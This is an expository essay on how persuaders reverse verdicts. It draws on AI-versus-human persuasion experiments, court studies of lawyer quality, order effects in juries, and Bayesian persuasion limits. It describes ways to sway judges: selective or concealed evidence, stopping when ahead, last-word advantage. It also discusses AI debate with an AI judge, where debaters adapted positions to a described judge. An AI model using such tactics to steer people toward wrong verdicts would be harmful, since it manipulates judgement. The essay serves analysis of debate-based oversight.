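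The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the ten proposals they expected to argue most persuasively, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. They raised support by 8.3 points, and the AI models raised it by 4.6 points more. The models seem to have done better mainly because they wrote more. They produced almost 300 words per reply within a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, their lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

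Hackenburg and colleagues also counted reversals in these 2026 experiments. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. The models raised support by about 14 points on average across all listeners, which makes their effect seem much smaller.

A single arguer can evidently reverse a large share of verdicts on contested questions, but the 48% figure doesn't measure whether the new verdicts were closer to the truth. The persuaders argued only in favour of the proposals, so it is unclear whether they could have turned supporters into opponents as easily. Most of the effect also faded, so a critic who reverses a verdict may have very little influence on what the person believes a year later. Among people who answered again after five to ten months, the models'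 effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### How much the lawyer matters

Courts provide a different kind of evidence about the value of a skilled arguer from experiments, in which researchers pay people a few pounds to talk for a quarter of an hour. Courts decide whether people go to prison, and they hear lawyers from both sides. Good lawyers may attract clients with strong cases, but researchers can avoid this problem where courts assign lawyers more or less at random.

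In Philadelphia, every fifth murder defendant who could not afford a lawyer was assigned to the public defenders' office, and judges appointed private lawyers for the others. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, used this rule to study 3,157 defendants. They estimate that public defenders reduced the murder conviction rate by 19% and the chance of a life sentence by 62%.

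The 19% figure is less certain than it sounds. The courts convicted 56.5% of the defendants they had assigned to private lawyers and 54.3% of those they had assigned to public defenders, a difference that could easily be chance. But many defendants changed lawyers after the assignment. Public defenders ended up representing 59% of the defendants assigned to them and 16% of those assigned to private lawyers, so the 2-point difference in convictions corresponds to an effect of about 5 points for the defendants whose representation the rule changed. Adjusting for the characteristics of defendants and cases raises the estimate to 11 points, or 19% of the original rate. This result is barely statistically significant, and it stops being significant after a standard correction for testing many outcomes. The evidence for the finding on life sentences is much stronger.

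Better speeches probably explain only part of these results. Anderson and Heaton found no clear effect on whether a defendant was convicted of *any* charge, and clients of public defenders were much more likely to plead guilty. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from negotiating with prosecutors rather than persuading a judge or jury. The public defenders also worked in pairs, with salaried investigators and their own budget for expert witnesses, so they could find evidence that a private lawyer would have missed.

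Cases with two defendants come closer to holding the evidence constant, although two people charged with the same murder need not be equally guilty. In 89 such cases, one defendant had a public defender and the other had an appointed lawyer. Public defenders won acquittals on all charges for 25 defendants, and appointed lawyers did so for 16. In *Make or Buy?*, Shem-Tov compared co-defendants in San Francisco on a larger scale and found that public defenders reduced the chance of a prison sentence by 22%.

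Results also vary between individual lawyers. *The Luck of the Draw* (Abrams and Yoon, 2007) studied 76 public defenders in Las Vegas whose office randomly divided 11,866 felony cases among them. Defendants with a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability were 14 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those with a lawyer at the 10th percentile. Lawyers with ten years' experience obtained terms 17% shorter than beginners did, while the rank of a lawyer's law school made no detectable difference. These results concern punishment and do not show how often a better lawyer would have turned a guilty verdict into an acquittal. Plea bargaining may also explain some of them.

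None of these studies can show whether better lawyers bring verdicts closer to the truth. Nobody has a reliable record of which defendants were actually guilty, and a good defence lawyer tries to get every client acquitted, guilty or not.

*The American Jury*, a classic study by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel, compared juries' verdicts with the verdicts the judges in the same trials would have given. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, a partial repeat by Hannaford-Agor, Eisenberg and colleagues almost 50 years later, found essentially the same rate of agreement, over 70% in more than 300 trials. Kalven and Zeisel thought juries disagreed with judges because close evidence frees a jury to follow values outside the law (Farrell and Givelber, *Liberation Reconsidered*, 2010), not because juries had misunderstood the evidence. When judge and jury disagree, the jury is usually the more lenient.

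This fits the conspiracy experiments, in which people near the middle of the scale needed only a little persuasion to change sides. In a close case, a lawyer may likewise need only a little skill to change the verdict. But we cannot infer from the rate of agreement how often advocacy decides a case, because the judge and jury heard the same lawyers. A closing speech that misled the jury could also have misled the judge, and the trial would then count as an agreement.

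## When the last speaker wins

A critic always speaks after the argument under attack, so some critics may reverse a verdict only because they had the last word. Psychologists call the tendency to give more weight to what one hears last the *recency effect*, and the tendency to give more weight to what one hears first the *primacy effect*. Either effect helps the side in the favoured position, whether or not it is right.

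In some experiments, people give more weight to the argument they hear last. This recency effect is weaker than that of the imaginary judge, who believed whoever spoke last.

### How order alone can decide a verdict

The best-known account of these effects is the *belief-adjustment model*, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. Their judge holds a belief *S* between 0 and 1, for instance that a defendant is guilty, and adjusts it after each new piece of evidence. Farmer (2011), in *Accumulating Evidence Based on Estimation Theory and Human Psychology*, restates the equations. If *e* is the strength of the new evidence, also between 0 and 1, they come to

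new belief = *S* − *αSe* for unfavourable evidence, and

new belief = *S* + *β*(1 − *S*)*e* for favourable evidence.

The constants *α* and *β* measure how sensitive the judge is to each kind of evidence, with 1 meaning full sensitivity. Unfavourable evidence removes a share of the existing belief, so it lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. Favourable evidence closes a share of the gap between the belief and 1, so it raises a weak belief more than a strong one.

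Suppose a fully sensitive judge starts at 0.5 and hears two arguments of strength 0.5, one for guilt and one against.

| Order | Start | After first argument | After second argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| For guilt, then against | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Against guilt, then for | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The first argument moves the belief by 0.25 and the second moves it back by 0.375. A judge who convicts whenever guilt seems more likely than not would therefore acquit in the first row and convict in the second, on the same evidence. A judge who followed Bayes' rule would end at 0.5 in both rows.

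If the favourable argument has strength *f* and the unfavourable one has strength *u*, a fully sensitive judge's final belief is *f* × *u* higher when the favourable argument comes last than when it comes first, whatever the starting belief. Two arguments of strength 0.5 produce a gap of 0.25, and the last speaker wins unless the judge starts out certain. If both strengths are 0.2, the gap is only 0.04, and order decides the verdict only for judges who start between about 0.47 and 0.53.

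Order therefore matters most when both arguers are persuasive, and it can make the stronger argument lose. If the case for guilt has strength 0.6 and the case against has strength 0.5, hearing the case for guilt first raises a judge's belief in guilt from 0.5 to 0.8. The case against then lowers it to 0.4, and the judge acquits.

When both arguments support the same conclusion, the equations give the same final belief in either order. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, which applies the model to financial decisions, notes that it predicts strong recency effects for conflicting evidence and no order effects for consistent evidence.

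Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993) confirmed the first prediction in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*. Conflicting evidence produced recency effects, which were larger when the two items were further apart and persisted after training in the task and in assessing the evidence. They found less support for the second prediction. The size of the effect depended mainly on the distance between the two items, even when both pointed the same way. This pattern would appear if people averaged the evidence. If a judge always moves a fixed fraction *w* of the way from the current belief toward the value of the latest item, the final beliefs under the two orders differ by *w*² times the distance between the items.

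The same equations can produce a primacy effect. Hogarth and Einhorn expected *α* and *β* to fall over a long series of evidence, as people become committed to what they already believe. In the worked example, the first speaker wins if the judge's sensitivity to the second argument falls below two-thirds.

### Who gets the last word in court

In US federal criminal trials, the prosecutor makes the first closing argument, the defence responds, and the prosecutor then rebuts. German law guarantees the last word to the defendant, and the courts have extended this right to defence lawyers. If the prosecutor replies to the defence's closing speech, the defence may speak again. Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, treat this as a real difference between the US and German systems, although comparative lawyers often find that apparent differences lead to the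 same result. English rules, like the German ones, let the defendant make final representations before the verdict.

Americans usually defend letting the prosecutor speak last by pointing to the burden of proof. The prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so the prosecutor should get the last chance to persuade the jury. Mitchell (2000), in *Why Should the Prosecutor Get the Last Word?*, doubts this reasoning but reports a second argument for the rule. The defendant can appeal if the prosecutor misbehaves in the final speech, but the prosecution has no remedy if the defence does.

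Some American states have made exceptions and let the defence argue last. When Mitchell wrote, Florida gave the last argument to defendants who offered no evidence except their own testimony. California gave it to the defence in the penalty phase of a trial, where neither side has the burden of proof. Minnesota had once given it to every defendant but later changed its law to let the prosecutor reply.

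These arguments are about fairness and about which mistakes a court should risk. They don't depend on which speaking order helps juries reach correct verdicts. If recency effects are real, giving the defence the last word will save some innocent defendants from conviction and free some guilty ones.

### Jurors who saw the same evidence in different orders

Engel and colleagues looked for such an effect by asking people to act as jurors in the case of an employee accused of stealing from a company safe. The prosecution's evidence included a confident eyewitness, an uncommon type of car and the fact that few people knew the access code. The strongest evidence for the defence was that someone had seen the employee shortly afterwards in a place that was hard to reach in that time. Participants could see each of the twelve pieces of evidence only once.

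In the first experiment, 221 people saw either the prosecution's evidence followed by the defence's, or a mixture of the two. Those who saw the defence's evidence last thought guilt less likely, but the difference in verdicts between the groups could have been due to chance. The second experiment, with 332 people, added a third group who saw the prosecution's evidence last, and this time order clearly affected verdicts. Among people who gave only a final verdict, about 28% convicted when the defence came last, 41% when the evidence was mixed and 55% when the prosecution came last.

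The other participants also gave a provisional verdict after half the evidence. The table shows the percentages Engel and colleagues estimate for this group.

| Order of evidence | Leaned toward conviction halfway | Convicted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution first, defence last | 61% | 33% |
| Mixed | 27% | 45% |
| Defence first, prosecution last | 12% | 58% |

In the first and last rows, the second half of the evidence overturned the majority view. In the version of the case that Engel and colleagues used, the probability of guilt was above 99.9%, so a guilty verdict counts as right. When the defence came last, right verdicts fell from 61% to 33%, so at least 46% of the jurors who had leaned toward the right verdict abandoned it. When the prosecution came last, wrong verdicts fell from 88% to 42%, so at least 52% of the jurors who had leaned toward the wrong verdict abandoned it.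 The reversal ratio is therefore only about 1.1, even though the evidence as a whole pointed overwhelmingly to guilt.

Calling every acquittal wrong is a little harsh. The jurors were told to convict only if they had no reasonable doubt, and on average they put the probability of guilt between 50% and 70%. A juror who thinks a defendant is 65% likely to be guilty should acquit.

The study's title is a recommendation, which Engel and colleagues favour because they regard convicting an innocent person as a worse mistake than acquitting a guilty one. In this case, putting the defence last made jurors wrong more often, with 67% acquitting a defendant who was almost certainly guilty. Engel and colleagues varied the order of the evidence, not of the closing speeches, and accept that a long trial beforehand might weaken the effect of a final speech. A journal published the experiments three years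 later as *Coherence-based reasoning and order effects in legal judgments* (2020).

Mock jurors are usually amateurs, but legal professionals also seem to be swayed by what comes last. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) gave summaries of real Polish criminal cases to 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training. Each summary had an incriminating half and an exonerating half. People rated guilt higher when the incriminating half came last, and the size of this effect did not differ significantly between the four groups. With only 18 prosecutors and 22 attorneys, the study could have missed moderate differences, but the judges' average of 14 years of experience evidently did not make them immune.

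### Judging as you go and judging at the end

People can rate a case after each piece of evidence (*step-by-step judgement*) or once after hearing all of it (*end-of-sequence judgement*). *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025) compared the two methods with 159 people. The case was loosely modelled on that of Sally Clark, an English mother whose convictions for murdering her two sons were quashed by the Court of Appeal in 2003. Each side had four pieces of evidence.

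People who judged step by step put the probability of guilt at 0.67 when the prosecution came last and at 0.48 when the defence did, and their verdicts also differed with the order. The end-of-sequence group showed no significant order effect, although its members also gave one rating between the two sides' evidence. This group had only 78 members, so the study could have missed a small effect.

A second experiment combined the two methods. Ninety-three people judged the first side's evidence piece by piece, then saw all of the other side's evidence together and gave a single rating. The average rating was 61% when the prosecution went last and 55% when the defence did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that the recency effect came from judging the *later* evidence piece by piece. They suggest that people who see a set of evidence all at once fit it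 into a story, which depends less on the order of its parts.

The step-by-step judges reasoned fairly well by their own standards. Qiao and Lagnado asked them how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty, and if the defendant were innocent. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate how far each person's belief should have moved, and the actual ratings mostly matched. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in any order as long as the strength of each item stays fixed, so order probably changed how strong the evidence seemed, which teaching judges to combine evidence correctly would not fix.

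Asking for only one verdict, at the end, does not reliably remove the last speaker's advantage either. In Engel and colleagues' second experiment, the gap between 28% and 55% appeared among people who gave no provisional verdict. Hogarth and Einhorn had predicted something like this for complicated cases, because people who cannot hold all the evidence in mind will update as they go, even if not asked to. Qiao and Lagnado acknowledge that their own case may have been too easy to make people do this. Their participants who judged only at the end saw each side's evidence as a set, whereas the jurors in the safe case saw each item once and could not return to it.

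Experiments have also produced conflicting results on whether giving an interim verdict strengthens the effect of order. Engel and colleagues found that it made no difference. Wojciechowski and colleagues found that people who had rated the first half of a case gave more extreme final ratings, in the direction of the second half. For example, the exonerating half lowered ratings more among people who had already rated the incriminating half than among those who had not.

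Averages like these can also misrepresent how individuals behave. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, gave people four signals about which of two states was true. Each signal was more likely to be right than wrong, and people reported their belief after each one. In some sequences, three signals agreed and one conflicted. Most people ended with about the same belief wherever the conflicting signal came. But for between a quarter and a third of people, belief in the better-supported state was 25 to 57 percentage points lower when the conflicting signal came last than when it came earlier, and they often ended up favouring the less-supported state.

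In one version of the task, each signal was right 80% of the time, so three signals against one justified 94% confidence. A person who changes sides at that point has let one signal outweigh three. A moderate recency effect in a group may therefore come from a minority of people whose verdicts the last speaker can reverse quite easily, while the order of speakers hardly affects the majority.

### Why some experiments found that the first speaker wins

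Researchers have used the word "order" for several things, which accounts for part of the disagreement in the older literature. Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, tested a claim that recency effects pervade criminal trials. He thought earlier experiments had simulated courtroom procedure poorly, so he kept the structure of a trial and varied the order of witnesses and of their testimony. Simulated jurors gave the most guilty verdicts when the strongest prosecution witnesses and their most damaging testimony came first. This primacy effect is mainly a reason for a prosecutor to begin with the best witness. It doesn't show whether the prosecution as a whole would do better by going first or last.

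Costabile and Klein's 2005 experiment is harder to reconcile with Pennington's. When they moved one critical piece of incriminating evidence from the first witness to the last, mock jurors convicted more often. The jurors' memory of that evidence may explain the result. If so, recency effects should be strongest when jurors have a lot to remember, and evidence might lose the advantage of coming last if jurors could look it up.

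In 1959, Miller and Campbell tested the role of memory by varying the delays. Students read a shortened transcript of a damages lawsuit, with the plaintiff's material in one block and the defendant's in the other. When they read the blocks back to back and gave their opinions a week later, the first block had more influence. When they read the blocks a week apart and gave their opinions straight after the second, the second block had more influence.

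A simple explanation is that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly, so a speech from a minute ago has a large advantage over one from last week. Once both speeches are about a week old, that advantage is gone, and any benefit of speaking first can show. Closing speeches in a trial follow one another closely, but a jury may deliberate for days, so the final rebuttal could matter less by the verdict than when the jury left the courtroom.

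The timing of people's judgements explains some of the other results. Kerstholt and Jackson (1998) found a recency effect whenever people assessed guilt after each piece of evidence. When people assessed it only at the end, the effect appeared only if they had also received background information. Stone's 1969 experiment, which Engel and colleagues review, does not fit this pattern. His mock jurors marked tentative verdicts along the way, which should have favoured the last side, but he found a clear primacy effect.

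A speaker's chance to answer the other side's case also matters. In 1962 Insko compared statements that presented only one side's evidence with statements that also discussed and dismissed the opponent's. When only one speaker addressed the opposing evidence, that speaker had the advantage, whether they spoke first or second. So some of the apparent benefit of speaking last may come from replying, which the last speaker is usually best placed to do. This benefit need not be unfair, since the reply may expose a real flaw.

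### The second debater's advantage with an AI judge

An AI judge has the whole transcript when it decides, so ordinary forgetting cannot explain a last-speaker advantage. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) looked for such an advantage in debates between four models: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. They covered 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, and each debater had three turns of about 200 words.

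In a *sequential* debate, the second debater reads the first's latest turn before replying and has the final word. In a *simultaneous* debate, both write each turn at the same time and see only the earlier rounds. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates. The second debater won significantly more than half of them in five of the six pairings, all except o3 against Gemini.

Speaking last may not fully explain the second debater's advantage. Before each sequential debate, the first debater chose which answer to defend, and the second had to defend the other. Carro and colleagues had told the first debater that the judge held views opposed to the debater's own, and the models often responded by choosing the answer such a judge would like. First debaters therefore often argued against their own beliefs, which made them less persuasive in these experiments. They may also have argued against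 the judge's beliefs, because the real judge did not hold the views described and had instructions to be objective.

Running each debate again with the other model opening does not separate the effect of speaking last from the effect of the answer defended. If both models pick the same answer when they open, the second debater always defends the opposite answer and may win because of that answer. A cleaner test would fix the answers in advance and have each one defended first in half the debates.

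Carro and colleagues also measured how often the judge chose the same answer to a question, whoever argued for it.

| Format | Verdicts per question | Average share for the judge's usual answer | Share expected from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

The share cannot fall below 50%, because the usual answer is whichever one the judge chose more often. Even a judge who tossed a coin would usually score above 50%, since a small number of tosses rarely splits evenly. The actual judge scored well above that in all three formats and was most consistent in the two kinds of debate.

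The judge kept choosing the same answer on most questions, even though the debaters changed and some were much more persuasive than others. Carro and colleagues think the judge's prior beliefs played a large part. But one side may simply have had better arguments, since some questions were easy, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications he does not have. Either way, these debaters were far from able to reverse any verdict they chose. The questions had no agreed right answers, so the results cannot show whether the judge was right to resist persuasion.

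### Separating an argument from its position

When some judges side with the last speaker regardless of the arguments, a reversal is weaker evidence against the first verdict. Suppose a critic's arguments would reverse 40% of wrong verdicts and 10% of right ones if speaking order had no effect. Now suppose a third of judges side with whoever spoke last, a more extreme version of Sarnoff's minority. The table shows both cases when 80% of first verdicts are right.

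| | Wrong verdicts reversed | Right verdicts reversed | Confidence in first verdict after a reversal | Confidence if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No order effect | 40% | 10% | 50% | 86% |
| A third side with the last speaker | 60% | 40% | 73% | 86% |

The order effect cuts the reversal ratio from 4 to 1.5, and a reversal then lowers confidence in the first verdict much less.

The last column doesn't change because judges who always side with the last speaker never keep a verdict that a critic has attacked. Every verdict that survives therefore comes from a judge who responded to the arguments. Fewer verdicts survive when the critic has the last word, but survival is as good a sign as before that a verdict is right. This holds only if judges who always side with the last speaker are equally common among those who were right at first and those who were wrong.

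Hearing the case in both orders can remove the effect of position. In the belief-adjustment model, if a fully sensitive judge starts at 0.5, the average of the two final beliefs is

0.5 + (*f* − *u*)/2,

which is above 0.5 exactly when the favourable argument is the stronger one. In the earlier example with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, the judge ends at 0.4 in one order and 0.7 in the other. The average is 0.55, on the side of the stronger argument. An AI judge can hear both versions from scratch. A person cannot forget the first version, so human experiments need a separate group for each order. Swapping the order identifies the more persuasive argument, which may still be the false one.

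Researchers can swap the order of a finished transcript only if the debaters wrote their turns simultaneously, because in a sequential debate the second debater's text answers the first's and would make no sense before it. Simultaneous turns also take away the second debater's extra chance to reply. They do not remove recency effects by themselves, because the judge still reads one text last, so Carro and colleagues showed the judge each simultaneous debate in both orders. But neither side can answer what the other writes in the final round, so both can save a false claim for the end, whereas in a sequential debate only the second debater can.

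Delaying the judgement is harder to combine with the reversal test. To observe a reversal, researchers need one verdict before the critic speaks and another afterwards, and recency effects appear most consistently in this kind of step-by-step judgement. They can avoid the problem by having one group decide after the opening argument and another decide only after hearing both arguments, but, as in the quiz experiment, this design shows only the net change. Waiting a few days before asking for the verdict would remove the advantage of a fresh memory, though in Miller and Campbell's experiment the students who waited a week favoured the side they had read first.

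## How far selected evidence can move a judge who reasons by probability

An ideal judge, who changes beliefs only by the rules of probability, would not make the mistake of weighing the same evidence differently depending on when it is heard. Such a judge can still change sides, as the one watching the coin boxes did, and an arguer who selects the evidence can use this to win wrong verdicts. But the arguer's success rate has exact limits as long as the judge knows how the arguer selected the evidence and works out its meaning without the arguer's help.

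### Why order and averages protect the judge

The ideal judge follows Bayes' rule. In the form used by de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, the odds on a hypothesis after seeing evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by a *likelihood ratio*. This is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If the judge learns *A* and then *B*, the two multiplications give

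final odds of guilt = prior odds × *P*(*A* and *B* | guilty) / *P*(*A* and *B* | innocent).

Learning *B* first gives the same result, though the order can change how many times the judge switches sides along the way. Suppose a judge starts 30% confident of guilt, or odds of 3 to 7, and convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor's evidence multiplies the odds by 4, and the defence's divides them by 3. If the prosecutor goes first, the judge's confidence in guilt rises to 63% and then falls to 36%, so the judge switches sides twice. If the defence goes first, it falls to 12.5% and then rises to 36%, so the judge favours acquittal throughout.

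Probability also prevents an arguer from raising the judge's belief on average. Suppose a forensic test is right 80% of the time and the same judge sees its results for 100 defendants, 30 of them guilty. The test comes back positive for 24 guilty and 14 innocent defendants, so a positive result means a 63% chance of guilt. It comes back negative for 6 guilty and 56 innocent defendants, so a negative result means a 10% chance. With 38 positive and 62 negative results, the average belief is still 30%. The same is true of any evidence *E*, because

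*P*(*E*) × *P*(guilty | *E*) + *P*(not *E*) × *P*(guilty | not *E*) = *P*(guilty).

This average covers guilty and innocent defendants together. The test raises the judge's average belief in guilt from 30% to 52% among the guilty and lowers it to 20% among the innocent. Honest evidence therefore tends to move an ideal judge toward the truth in both groups.

Both sides may still expect the test to help them. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when two people start with different beliefs, each expects more informative evidence to bring the other closer to their own view. A prosecutor who is 70% sure of guilt expects the test to raise the judge's belief to about 43% on average. A defence lawyer who thinks guilt is only 10% likely expects the test to lower the judge's belief to about 24% on average.

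### The prosecutor who designs the investigation

But a prosecutor only needs the judge to be confident enough to convict. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how to exploit this. The judge in its example also starts at a 30% probability of guilt and convicts at 50%. The prosecutor, who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask the expert witnesses. The judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome.

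| Investigation | Guilty defendants convicted | Innocent defendants convicted | Total convictions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 0 |
| Reveals the truth every time | 30 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 30 |
| The prosecutor's best design | 30 of 30 | 30 of 70 | 60 |

The prosecutor's best design produces an incriminating report on every guilty defendant and on three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Half of the defendants with such a report are guilty, which just meets the judge's standard. The judge therefore convicts 60 of every 100 defendants, knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

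The design never clears a guilty defendant, so the judge is certain that anyone acquitted is innocent. It also never makes the judge more confident of guilt than a conviction requires, because if it did, the prosecutor could convict more innocent people and still meet that threshold.

Without the investigation, the judge would acquit all 100 defendants and be right about 70. The investigation reverses all 30 wrong verdicts and 30 of the 70 right ones, so the reversal ratio is 2.33. That is the ratio at which accuracy doesn't change, so the judge is still right 70% of the time.

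An ideal judge with a 50% threshold can't do worse than this. Such a judge changes sides only when the new verdict is at least as likely to be right as the old one, so the reversal ratio must be at least as high as the odds the judge gave the first verdict. The earlier critic, with a ratio of 3, won over judges who were right 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1), but would fail against an ideal judge.

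### A limit on each side's power

The prosecutor's 60% is an instance of a general limit. Let *μ* be the judge's prior belief in guilt, *t* the belief needed to convict and *q* the probability of conviction. Belief is at least *t* whenever the judge convicts and at least zero otherwise, so the average belief is at least *qt*. The average must also equal *μ*, and therefore

*q* ≤ *μ*/*t*.

In the example, 0.3/0.5 is 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that an arguer cannot gain more from any other form of communication with such a judge, even one that lets the arguer lie or withhold facts.

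The judge starts with a belief in innocence of 1 − *μ* and acquits if that belief is at least about 1 − *t* after the evidence. The defence's highest possible chance of acquittal is therefore (1 − *μ*)/(1 − *t*), capped at 1. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example the ratio is above 1, so the defence can get an acquittal every time by presenting nothing.

The defence also has more power than the prosecutor when each has to overcome the same amount of confidence. If a judge who convicts only when at least 90% sure of guilt starts out 95% sure of innocence, the prosecutor can win a conviction at most 0.05/0.9, or about 6%, of the time. If the same judge starts out 95% sure of guilt, the defence can win an acquittal up to 0.05/0.1, or 50%, of the time. In 100 such cases, the 50 people acquitted would be the 5 innocent defendants and 45 guilty ones. A high standard of proof is meant to have this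 effect, but it makes reversals of convictions poor evidence that the convictions were wrong.

Even with a threshold of 50%, an ideal judge has little protection against selected evidence if the first arguer has left the judge's belief at the threshold. After the prosecutor's best investigation, 60 defendants face conviction and 30 of them are guilty. Suppose the defence orders a further test that exposes one of the 30 guilty defendants and clears everyone else. Of the 59 it clears, 29 are guilty, so the judge's belief in their guilt drops from 50% to 49% and the judge acquits them all. The defence has reversed all 30 wrong convictions and 29 of the 30 right ones, or only 1.03 wrong convictions for each right one. A prosecutor who expected this reply would have designed a more informative investigation.

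### An arguer who stops when ahead

An arguer might instead present evidence one piece at a time and stop as soon as the judge leans toward the verdict the arguer wants. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, compare this with the gambler's maxim "Stop when you are ahead". Scientists do something similar when they collect data until a result becomes statistically significant. In an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56% admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. With conventional significance tests, a researcher who keeps doing this will eventually get a significant result in favor of a false hypothesis.

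The method works much less well on an ideal judge, and Ramdas and colleagues use betting to explain why. Suppose the defendant is innocent, and a gambler with £1 bets on guilt at odds that are fair given that innocence. The gambler can bet so that each new piece of evidence multiplies the money by its likelihood ratio for guilt over innocence. Because the odds are fair, no stopping rule can give the gambler more than £1 on average. If the gambler plans to quit on reaching £*k*, the average is at least *k* times the chance of ever getting there, so that chance is at most 1/*k*.

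Jean Ville proved this result, now called Ville's inequality, in 1939. It holds for every stopping rule because the gambler's money can never fall below zero, as *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains. Casino schemes that double the bet after each loss seem to beat the odds only because they assume unlimited credit.

A judge who starts at even odds needs a likelihood ratio of 19 to become 95% confident. If the hypothesis is false, an arguer who can present evidence for as long as they like and stop at any time will succeed at most 1 time in 19. There is also a limit on how often such an arguer can bring a judge who holds the right verdict down to even odds.

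| Judge's confidence in the right verdict | Likelihood ratio needed to reverse it | Highest possible chance of reversal |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 67% |
| 70% | 2.33 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 25% |
| 95% | 19 | 5% |
| 99% | 99 | 1% |

The 43% in the second row is three-sevenths, the share of innocent defendants whom Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor convicts. The prosecutor could not convict any more of them, even with unlimited persistence.

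Under the same rule, an arguer is more likely to succeed when arguing for the truth. Suppose each piece of evidence points the right way two-thirds of the time, so that it doubles or halves the odds of guilt. To take a judge from even odds past 95%, the prosecutor needs five more pieces pointing to guilt than to innocence, which gives odds of 32 to 1. A prosecutor who keeps presenting evidence is certain to reach that lead eventually if the defendant is guilty, but has only a 1 in 32 chance of ever reaching it if the defendant is innocent. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) gives a general version of this result, in which an arguer is more likely to reach any likelihood ratio above 1 when the favoured hypothesis is true than when it is false.

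The judge does not need to know when the arguer planned to stop collecting evidence. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves that the final odds depend only on the evidence, whatever rule ended its collection, and *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) concludes that an experimenter who conceals the rule cannot thereby fool anyone who uses those odds. But the judge must see everything the arguer gathered before stopping.

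The judge's starting beliefs matter too. De Heide and Grünwald describe simulations in which sampling stopped once the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. The final odds were accurate when the researcher generated the data from the same prior beliefs used in the calculation. They could be misleading when the prior was a convenient default that nobody believed.

### Whether an arguer can guarantee success

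Ville's inequality limits large gains in the judge's belief, but an arguer might settle for a small gain that is certain. In 1996, the statisticians Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld asked whether someone could design an experiment that would raise the probability of a chosen hypothesis whatever the result. They called this reasoning to a foregone conclusion and gave conditions under which it is impossible. The judge's average belief after the experiment must then equal the prior, but if every result raised the belief, the average would be higher.

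That proof assumes *countable additivity*, which means that for an infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them happens equals the sum of their separate probabilities. Some theorists accept this only for finite lists, and then the average can differ from the prior.

For example, suppose two envelopes each contain a whole number, and a judge considers every whole number equally likely. Each number then has probability zero, although each envelope certainly contains one, so countable additivity fails. By symmetry, the judge might give each envelope an even chance of holding the larger number. If an arguer opens the first envelope and finds 7 million, the judge becomes certain that the second holds a larger number, because only finitely many whole numbers are that small. Any other number would have had the same effect, and opening the second envelope instead would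 make the judge certain that the first holds the larger number.

An arguer who chooses which envelope to open can thus produce either verdict. *Avoiding foregone conclusions* (Goldstein, 2001) analyses a paradox of this type. The paradox cannot arise when the evidence has only finitely many possible outcomes, as in any trial or debate of limited length.

### When the judge does not know about the selection

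The protection is much weaker against an arguer who secretly leaves evidence out. Suppose a prosecutor commissions ten genuine tests, each right two-thirds of the time, and shows the judge only the ones that point to guilt. A judge who starts with a 30% probability of guilt and assumes no tests were withheld will convict after seeing two of them. An innocent defendant has a 90% chance of getting at least two such results, and a guilty one is almost certain to, so the reversal ratio is about 1.1.

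If a prosecutor shows four test results to a judge who knows there were ten, the judge can infer that the other six pointed to innocence, and the judge's belief in guilt falls to 10%. A judge who thinks those four are the only tests becomes 87% confident of guilt.

Legal and scientific rules can supply this knowledge. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose important evidence favourable to the accused. They also point out that major medical journals consider a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Readers can then notice when a registered trial never reports its results.

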